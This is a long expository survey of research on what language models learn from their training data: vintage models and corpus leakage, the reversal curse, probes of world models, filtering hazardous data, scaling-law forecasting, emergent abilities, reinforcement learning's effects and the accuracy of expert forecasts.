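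The main advantage of talkie is that it avoids contamination. It was trained on text from before 1931, and Python did not exist until 1991, so it can't have memorised any Python programs. Levine and colleagues tested several pairs of vintage and modern models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They put other Python functions in the prompt as examples and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly as the researchers used more computation.

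Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a shift of five, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But a model that mostly copies its prompt and occasionally alters a character would also make this change in some of its 100 attempts. Counting how often the tested model swaps the sign when the problem doesn't call for an inverse would help separate the two explanations.

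The absence of computers from a model's pretraining corpus may matter less once the model has trained on code. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm reports fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 records of software agents working on programming tasks. The fine-tuned model solved 4.48 per cent of 446 problems from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The web twin solved 5.75 per cent after the same fine-tuning, and the margins of error overlap. These are a single developer's own measurements, and both scores are so low that a difference between the models would be hard to detect.

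### Old models on modern tests

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller vintage model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters. They used 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913, making about 2.6 passes over the corpus. They compared the model with talkie and with two models trained on modern text, GPT-2 XL from 2019 and the much newer Qwen3-4B.

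One test was ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Another was HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday activity. To measure how much HellaSwag's modern wording affected the scores, the researchers kept only questions on fairly timeless topics, such as cooking and fishing. They then had a modern model rewrite these with old-fashioned settings and prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

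| Model | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag, timeless topics | The same, in period prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

On ARC-Easy, TypewriterLM scored lower than GPT-2 XL, a model about a fifth of its size, and talkie beat GPT-2 XL by only 5 points. These scores may understate what the two vintage models learned from old text, because a test's language can affect the results. On HellaSwag, rewriting the questions' prose cut GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM from 12 points to about 1, and Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than 2. The rewritten test has 2,048 questions instead of 5,362, so its questions may differ in difficulty, but that would not easily explain why the modern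 models got worse while the vintage ones got better or stayed about the same. A large part of the original gap on HellaSwag therefore came from the language of the test.

The results are also easy to overstate. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9 per cent and GPT-2 XL 28.2 per cent, neither much better than the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing. Luo and colleagues nevertheless take this as a sign of "nontrivial reasoning capability".

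Elicitation made an even larger difference than wording. Luo and colleagues asked the models about historical events and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some accurate information that wasn't in the question. Talkie's base model answered correctly for 2.9 per cent of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5 per cent for the version trained to follow instructions. The base model had probably learned many of these facts but seldom answered in the required form. Post-training may also have added some knowledge, because it included conversations written partly by a modern model.

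In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on old text writes better old-fashioned prose than a model trained on the web, as one might expect. They used 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 and scored the answers in two ways, which gave opposite rankings.

The first method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to an authentic answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model did best of the seven models scored this way. It preferred the authentic answer in 39.5 per cent of the fill-in-the-blank questions, against 18.2 per cent for its web twin. The second method has the model write its own answer. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, the same base model scored 1.5 and the instruction-trained version 6.3. GPT-6 Astra, a commercial reasoning model, scored 93.0. When the task was to write a passage from a particular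 time and social setting, the instruction-trained talkie scored 32.9, better than GPT-4o's 26.0 but far below Astra's 71.4. Talkie's prose also seemed about 13 years too modern on average, compared with 4 years for Astra's.

The commercial models have had far more training of every kind, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data's date. Their training data may also have included some of the books. To check, the researchers asked four modern models to fill in obscure names from the texts, and got no correct answers in 240 tries. Underwood and colleagues suggest that telling one period from another may require knowledge beyond either, which a model trained only on old text lacks. Whatever the reason, talkie's corpus was a good guide to which sentences the model would assign high probability, but a poor guide to how well it would write.

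### When later text leaks in

A vintage model is trained only on text from before a cutoff date. If it does something that no such text could have shown it how to do, researchers can argue that it must have worked out how. The argument fails if the corpus contains later text.

Talkie's corpus contains some text written after its cutoff date. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his laws, though it gave the wrong year for two of them. It also learned something about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can enter through documents with the wrong date in their records, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus for anachronistic phrases, but some documents got through. Even if only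 one token in 10,000 came from later text, the corpus would contain 26 million such tokens.

Leakage casts more doubt on a model's successes than on its failures. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If one did, sceptics could reasonably ask whether a few pages of later physics had slipped into its training data, but a leak would be no reason to doubt a failure. How much a leak matters also depends on its topic. Talkie's knowledge of the New Deal undermines claims that it can forecast the 1930s, but has little bearing on whether it learned Python from its prompt.

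Developers check for leaks by measuring how surprising descriptions of dated events are to a model. Events after 1930 were more surprising to talkie than earlier ones, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for TypewriterLM and other vintage models, but not for a modern model. They also asked the instruction-trained talkie directly about 1,025 events after 1930. It gave both the right year and further correct information for none of them, and showed some knowledge of only 0.9 per cent. These low scores don't rule out a leak, because a model can contain knowledge that rarely appears in its answers. Talkie passed the stricter test, which required both the year and further information, for only a third of the earlier events that its training data should have covered.

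Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to errors in library records. For journals and other series, the recorded date may be the year the series began, so if a journal was founded before 1913, the training data could include volumes published decades later.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a vintage model as capable as GPT-3 in summer 2026, but no vintage model larger than talkie appears to have come out by early October. Newer projects have instead extended the idea to other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) uses Polish text from before 1918, and Liu's *Lüshi-1840* (2026) uses classical Chinese.

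Liu's first attempt shows how far a stated cutoff can be from the real one. He wanted Chinese text from before 1840, but the books were undated, so he assigned each to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also a dynasty's name. The resulting corpus had very little text from the two centuries before 1840 and some from long after. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reigns ending with the one current in 1840, it began to write the name of the next reign.

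Liu re-dated the books, cleaned them and trained a new model with 983 million parameters. He tested it on year-by-year histories compiled after the cutoff, dividing its prediction error on each passage by that of a modern model. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. It barely changed for four modern models measured the same way. But the rise began in the 1820s, because many of the court records in the corpus stop in 1820. To check this explanation, Liu trained two smaller models, one with later court records and one without. Adding the records reduced the rise from a factor of 1.33 to 1.16.

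The test measures how well the corpus covers a period, not whether it contains later text. Liu searched the cleaned corpus for signs of later text that his cleaning rules had not used. He found at least four books written after 1840 and a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of his tests on the model had revealed them. Passing such tests is weak evidence that a corpus is clean, so researchers who want to rely on a cutoff also have to search the text itself.

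### Facts that work in only one direction

Researchers can avoid leakage by inventing the facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) made up people and gave each a description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on many rewordings of these sentences. Because the people and their achievements were fictional, the model could have learned about them only from this training.

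When the training sentences put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name for about 97 per cent of descriptions. When given the name and asked for the description, it was almost never right. Models trained with the name first failed when given the description and asked for the name. They gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so better prompting would have been unlikely to help.

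A model trained on "A is B" can fail to produce A when asked about B, though models can usually answer in both directions if the sentence is in the prompt. The problem lies in what training stores, not in a failure to understand that "A is B" implies "B is A". Next-token prediction rewards a model for producing B after A, and an adjustment that achieves this need not make A more likely after B.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but often failed to name him as her son. This evidence is weaker than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data stated each fact in each direction.

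Changes to training can reduce the reversal curse, so it isn't a permanent limit of language models. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced it by training models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. In 2025 Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. It was worse than GPT-4o at giving the next line of a poem but better at giving the previous line. The curse thus depends on the order in which training presents a fact, so someone who knows only that a fact appeared in the data can't assume that a model will answer every question the fact would settle.

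### Board games, streets and orbits

Controlled training can also show whether a model that predicts sequences well has learned about what produces them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of random legal moves from the board game Othello. The training data included no board or rules, yet almost every move the trained model predicted was legal. To test whether it had just memorised games, they trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That version still made almost no illegal moves in games with that opening.

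They then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong for less than 2 per cent of squares. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so they also altered the activity until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour. The model's proposed moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced it. This is strong evidence that the model used an internal record of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a much simpler probe works if it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

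In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. They got a very different result, even though their models seemed to have learned the map by the standards of the Othello study. The models almost always proposed a possible turn, and a probe could usually recover the current location.

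The researchers added two requirements. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different junctions, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. The taxi models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by one model's routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over others. The errors also made detours harder to handle. For a model trained on the shortest routes, forcing a detour at about 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid journeys from nearly all to about two thirds.

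The training data explains a good part of the difference. A model trained on random walks through the city coped much better with detours than one trained on the shortest routes. An Othello model trained on random games did well on the new tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Expert games and efficient routes cover only a small part of what could happen, so a model can predict them well without learning the rest.

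In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Newton explained such orbits with a single law, in which two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had learned this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict the forces too. Instead it predicted them badly. The formula that best fitted its predictions bore no resemblance to Newton's, and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

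A model doesn't need to represent forces to predict positions, so testing it for forces is arguably the wrong test. Kepler had learned something about planets when he described their orbits accurately, before Newton explained them. But Kepler's laws were the same for every planet, whereas the changing formulas suggest that this model relied on different shortcuts for different systems. It would be risky to expect such a model to handle a kind of system that its training data did not include.

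These experiments show that a model can predict accurately with either a coherent or an incoherent internal record, even when the architecture is much the same. To tell which kind a model has, researchers have to change something, such as the board or the route, and see whether the predictions still make sense. None of the experiments settles what a large language model has learned about the world.

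### Removing a subject from the data

Developers could make models safer by removing hazardous text from the training corpus, if this keeps the models from learning what the text contains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed documents about hazardous topics in biology from a pretraining corpus. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and compared them with an otherwise similar model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

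The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the hazardous topics, and about as well on general tests. Since the filter was the main difference between the models, this is evidence that it caused the lower scores on hazardous topics. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, far more than earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. This suggests that the knowledge was missing, whereas safeguards added later often leave it in place and only make the model less likely to output it.

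However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, because they had kept the general ability to read a passage and apply it. If a subject is absent from the training data, a base model probably can't recall it unaided, but a deployed system that can search the web or read a user's documents may still be able to use it. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that developers need other safeguards as well as filtering.

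Even the narrower conclusion depends on the filter and the size of the model. Any filter will miss some documents, just as talkie's missed some about Roosevelt, and a larger model may learn from fewer of them. It may also infer some of the removed content from related material that the developers had good reason to keep. Talkie had small successes with Python after seeing only a few examples in the prompt, although its corpus predates programming languages.

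## Forecasting abilities from compute, loss and training method

Controlled experiments usually involve small models, so applying their results to a larger one requires a forecast. Developers also need forecasts before they pay for a large training run. They can predict a new model's loss accurately, but its skills have been harder to predict.

### From compute to loss

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. As developers add compute, making both the model and its training data larger, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the formula

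L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the loss, C is compute, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. No reader can know what a novelist will call the next character.

Suppose the irreducible loss c is 1 nat, the exponent b is −0.1 and a small model has a loss of 2 nats. Ten times as much compute would leave 79 per cent of the reducible loss, for a total loss of 1.79 nats. Ten thousand times as much would leave 40 per cent, for a total of 1.40 nats.

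OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results.

Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can fall as predicted even if a particular skill does not improve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with identical pretraining loss can differ substantially on tasks. Loss predicts task performance better when the models share training data, tokenisation and architecture, as they usually do in one developer's series of test runs.

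### What OpenAI could and couldn't forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI also tried to forecast a skill directly, using HumanEval, the set of short programming problems on which Levine and colleagues later tested talkie. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that, averaged over problems,

−mean log(pass rate) ≈ αC^(−β),

where α and β are positive constants. If the left-hand side is 2.3 for a small model, its typical pass rate is about 10 per cent. With β = 0.2, a model with 1,000 times the compute would have a value of 0.58, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 56 per cent.

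OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

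The method works only for problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in many attempts, since the logarithm of a measured pass rate of zero is undefined. It can therefore forecast how quickly a rare success becomes common, but not when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller models fail.

Some trends even change direction. The Inverse Scaling Prize competition collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One task, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether the person was right to take it. The answer should depend on the odds, but a model may judge by the outcome. Accuracy on this task fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a decline. OpenAI cites this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

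### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed close to chance as models grew and then rose sharply. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about five times the compute to do better.

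Researchers can be wrong when they infer a model's limits from its training objective. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the objective of predicting the next token might be responsible, and proposed training a model that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3. Scaling PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters was enough to bring its score clearly above chance.

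The model size at which an ability appears can also vary. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks that GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed, although both have more than twice as many parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason. Instruction tuning at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon made it work with 11 billion. A claim that an ability requires 100 billion parameters may therefore be true only of the training recipes researchers have tried so far.

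### Does the scoring rule create the jump?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If p is the probability that a model gets each token right, and an answer counts only if all n tokens are right, then

exact-match score ≈ pⁿ, but average number of wrong tokens ≈ n(1 − p).

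For a ten-token answer, the two measures give very different impressions of the same model:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A researcher who plots only the last column sees an ability appear from almost nothing, even though the number of wrong tokens shows that the model was improving all along. The formula for exact match assumes that errors are independent, as LeCun did when he used the same formula to argue that models fail on long texts. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this assumption is false, but say that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

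Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a true score of 0.1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact match but added more questions, even the smallest model beat chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those metrics.

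A better test is to rescore the same answers. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks, for example by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

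This explains why a score can jump while the model changes gradually, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict when the jump will come. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance, but they could not use this improvement to predict the model size at which scores would rise. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the argument had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

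Jumps on multiple-choice tests are also harder to explain by the scoring rule than jumps on long sums, because errors can't multiply when the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple choice has its own threshold, because a question scores 1 as soon as the correct option becomes the most probable. But if the questions varied widely in difficulty, the model would cross these thresholds at different sizes and its average score would rise gradually. For the average to jump, the model has to cross many of them at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why it would.

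All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, so for the customer, the useful ability appears only once the error rate is low enough. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric may depend on what people want, and they don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

Choosing a smoother metric also requires knowing what to measure. Bowman (2023) notes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that researchers seem to have discovered GPT-3's ability to learn practical tasks from a few examples only after training it. Several months after its public release, they discovered that it reasons better when it writes out its steps. Until they knew to measure these abilities, they had no curve to extrapolate for either one.

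### Chance differences between training runs

Chance differences between training runs may also explain sudden gains. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of the same size several times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights, among other things. Some runs learned a task well and others hardly learned it at all, with few in between.

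Suppose one training run in ten produces a model with a given ability at one size, three in ten at the next and seven in ten at the largest, so the probability of success rises steadily. A developer who can afford only one run per size may see two failures followed by a success, and conclude that the ability appears only at the largest size. Zhao and colleagues found that the random seed could determine whether the trend looked smooth or abrupt, on tests that included multiple-choice questions and grammar. The pattern remained when they measured loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. The results come partly from artificial tasks, and nobody can afford to train the largest models dozens of times to see how much their abilities vary.

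The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes evidence that some jumps still appear under smoother metrics. The disagreement is partly about what "emergent" means. Schaeffer and colleagues call an ability emergent only if the model's outputs change sharply and unpredictably, whereas Wei and colleagues require only that small models lack it and large ones have it. The ability to do long sums can meet Wei's definition without meeting Schaeffer's.

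### From loss to task scores

Many forecasters now predict how the loss on a task's correct answers will fall with compute, and then estimate how accuracy depends on that loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes how researchers have fitted both steps using small models that together took about 1 per cent of the target model's compute.

How well these forecasts work depends on the task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. A forecaster who has checked the method on one set of tasks therefore can't assume it will work on another.

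*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones, so its score depends on the probabilities of all the options, while the loss depends only on that of the correct one.

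Say a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong option 0.01. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model's loss on the correct option is 0.69 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong. Wrong options in a good test are plausible by design, so a better model of text may make them more probable too. To forecast the score, researchers would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale.

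Averaging the loss also discards information. If a larger model predicts names better but numbers slightly worse, the two changes may cancel out. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this by training a neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's losses on individual tokens and its earlier scores. On average over 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy 44 per cent better than a conventional method that fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss. This suggests that the average hides useful information. But a learned forecaster relies on the next training run resembling past ones, and it gives less insight into why a skill improves.

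Performance also depends on the length of the input. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models performance as a function of both training compute and the amount of context in the prompt. The paper fits this function to versions of Llama-2 extended to read longer inputs, and reports that it held over three orders of magnitude in compute and four in context length. A forecast that assumes short prompts could therefore be wrong when a user gives the model a book.

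### Learning from models that others have released

Few researchers can train their own series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses about 100 models that developers had already released. Compute alone predicts these models' scores poorly, because some developers get much better models from the same compute than others do.

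Ruan and colleagues noticed that models that do well on one standard benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarise most of the differences between them. In a simplified version with one such number, S, the method has two equations:

S = a_f log C + b_f, and score ≈ σ(wS + v).

The constants a_f and b_f depend on the model family f, w and v depend on the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When wS + v rises in equal steps from −4 to −2 to 0, the score goes from 2 to 12 to 50 per cent, so the score looks flat and then climbs even though the underlying ability grows steadily.

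With this approach, researchers predicted stronger models' performance on several supposedly emergent tasks from weaker models' results. They could also predict, from scores on simpler benchmarks, how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents carrying out tasks over many steps. The models already existed, so these predictions are weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how high models with a given amount of pretraining compute can score after post-training, by fitting a curve near the top of the observed scores instead of through the middle. A low score may only mean that a developer did little post-training, so the best results from comparable models are a better guide to what is possible.

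Changes in training over time can make both methods less accurate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that earlier work found that training on the test tasks made scores look more predictable and made the effect of compute harder to separate from the effect of a model's age. A newer model may fit the curve because its developers prepared it for the benchmarks. Pretraining compute also excludes the reinforcement learning and long chains of thought that help current reasoning models.

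### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

People also infer abilities from the type of post-training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model and the version trained on human feedback did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, and concluded that exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has improved mathematics and coding scores much more. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

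The argument for the second view starts with how the training works. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training makes the ones that pass the automatic check more likely. If every solution is wrong, the model has no success to learn from. With a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, a group of 16 contains at least one correct solution about 15 per cent of the time. At 0.01 per cent, this happens about once in 600 groups.

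Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them.

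A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Out of 100 problems, a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 80 and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 50 problems and no chance of solving the other 50. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 8 to 45 per cent, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 100 attempts has fallen from about 80 to 50 per cent. Training has concentrated the model's answers on approaches that already worked, and the model has lost rarer ones that would have solved other problems.

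Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, they found that imitating a stronger model's solutions could add new reasoning patterns.

With so many attempts, lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to some of the hardest problems, and found that the base models had usually produced at least one valid chain of thought. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and found that, by this stricter measure, reinforcement learning did extend what models could solve. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate its judgments were.

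*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) replied that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. A team at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep training stable, they limited how far the model could drift from a reference version and periodically reset that reference. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics problems, where it was already strong, there was little or no gain when the models were allowed many attempts.

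This is good evidence that the pattern Yue and colleagues found isn't universal. But the starting model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, so it wasn't strictly a base model. The experiment also used a small model, which leaves more room for improvement. And zero successes in a few hundred attempts don't prove the chance of success was zero.

If only reliable success counts as a capability, then reinforcement learning clearly adds capabilities, which settles part of the dispute. Yue and colleagues ask whether these capabilities were latent in the base model or absent from it.

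When a problem has many steps, a model that gets more reliable at each step can appear to have gained a new ability. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It solves the problem in about 0.1 per cent of attempts, so an evaluator who tries 100 times has only a 9 per cent chance of seeing a success. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the problem in about a third of attempts. The evaluator would probably record a new ability, although the model could already do every step some of the time.

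Combining steps may be a separate skill that a model has to learn. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one operation to the output of another. The model learned to combine pairs of operations it had not seen together and to handle longer chains than those in its training. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this result. The model could not have learned the invented operations in pretraining, so this is better evidence of a new skill than a gain on public mathematics problems. However, the experiment covered only one artificial task, and the model already knew the individual operations before the reinforcement learning.

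*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often raises single-attempt scores without extending what a base model can solve in many attempts. It attributes this to the model failing on the problems that most require new reasoning, and so getting no reward from them. It argues that training needs some outside structure before rewards can teach the model anything on these problems, and that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the problems, can supply it.

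If a model has had reinforcement learning on checkable problems, there is good reason to expect it to answer similar problems more reliably. This alone doesn't establish whether it can solve problems that its base model never could. That seems to depend on how often the starting model succeeded, how long the training lasted and how developers chose the problems. The evidence is also limited, because most published comparisons use open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

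### How experts' forecasts turned out

Experts can combine this evidence with what they know of developers' plans. Their record is mixed, and early forecasts were often too low. Bowman describes a 2021 competition in which professional forecasters, given access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best scores on two tests in each of the next four years. By summer 2022, actual results had passed the consensus forecast for 2024. In early 2023, GPT-4 passed the forecast for 2025 on the one test for which OpenAI had published a score.

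Specialist knowledge has not given forecasters a clear advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined predictions that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) did equally well overall. Those questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so the result is only weak evidence about forecasting AI.

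Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions from 421 people about the best scores at the end of that year. Some predicted before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, and others afterwards.

| Benchmark | Score before o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
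| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Some forecasts were too high and others too low. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they thought about how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating the existing trend. The forecasters also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might look dangerous.

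These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to be able to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. This view may have helped them at a time of rapid progress, but those who held it were no more accurate than those who expected the change later. The group as a whole was less accurate about effects outside benchmarks. It gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

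A more recent panel was too pessimistic about a hard programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a greater overall impact than experts had expected the previous summer.

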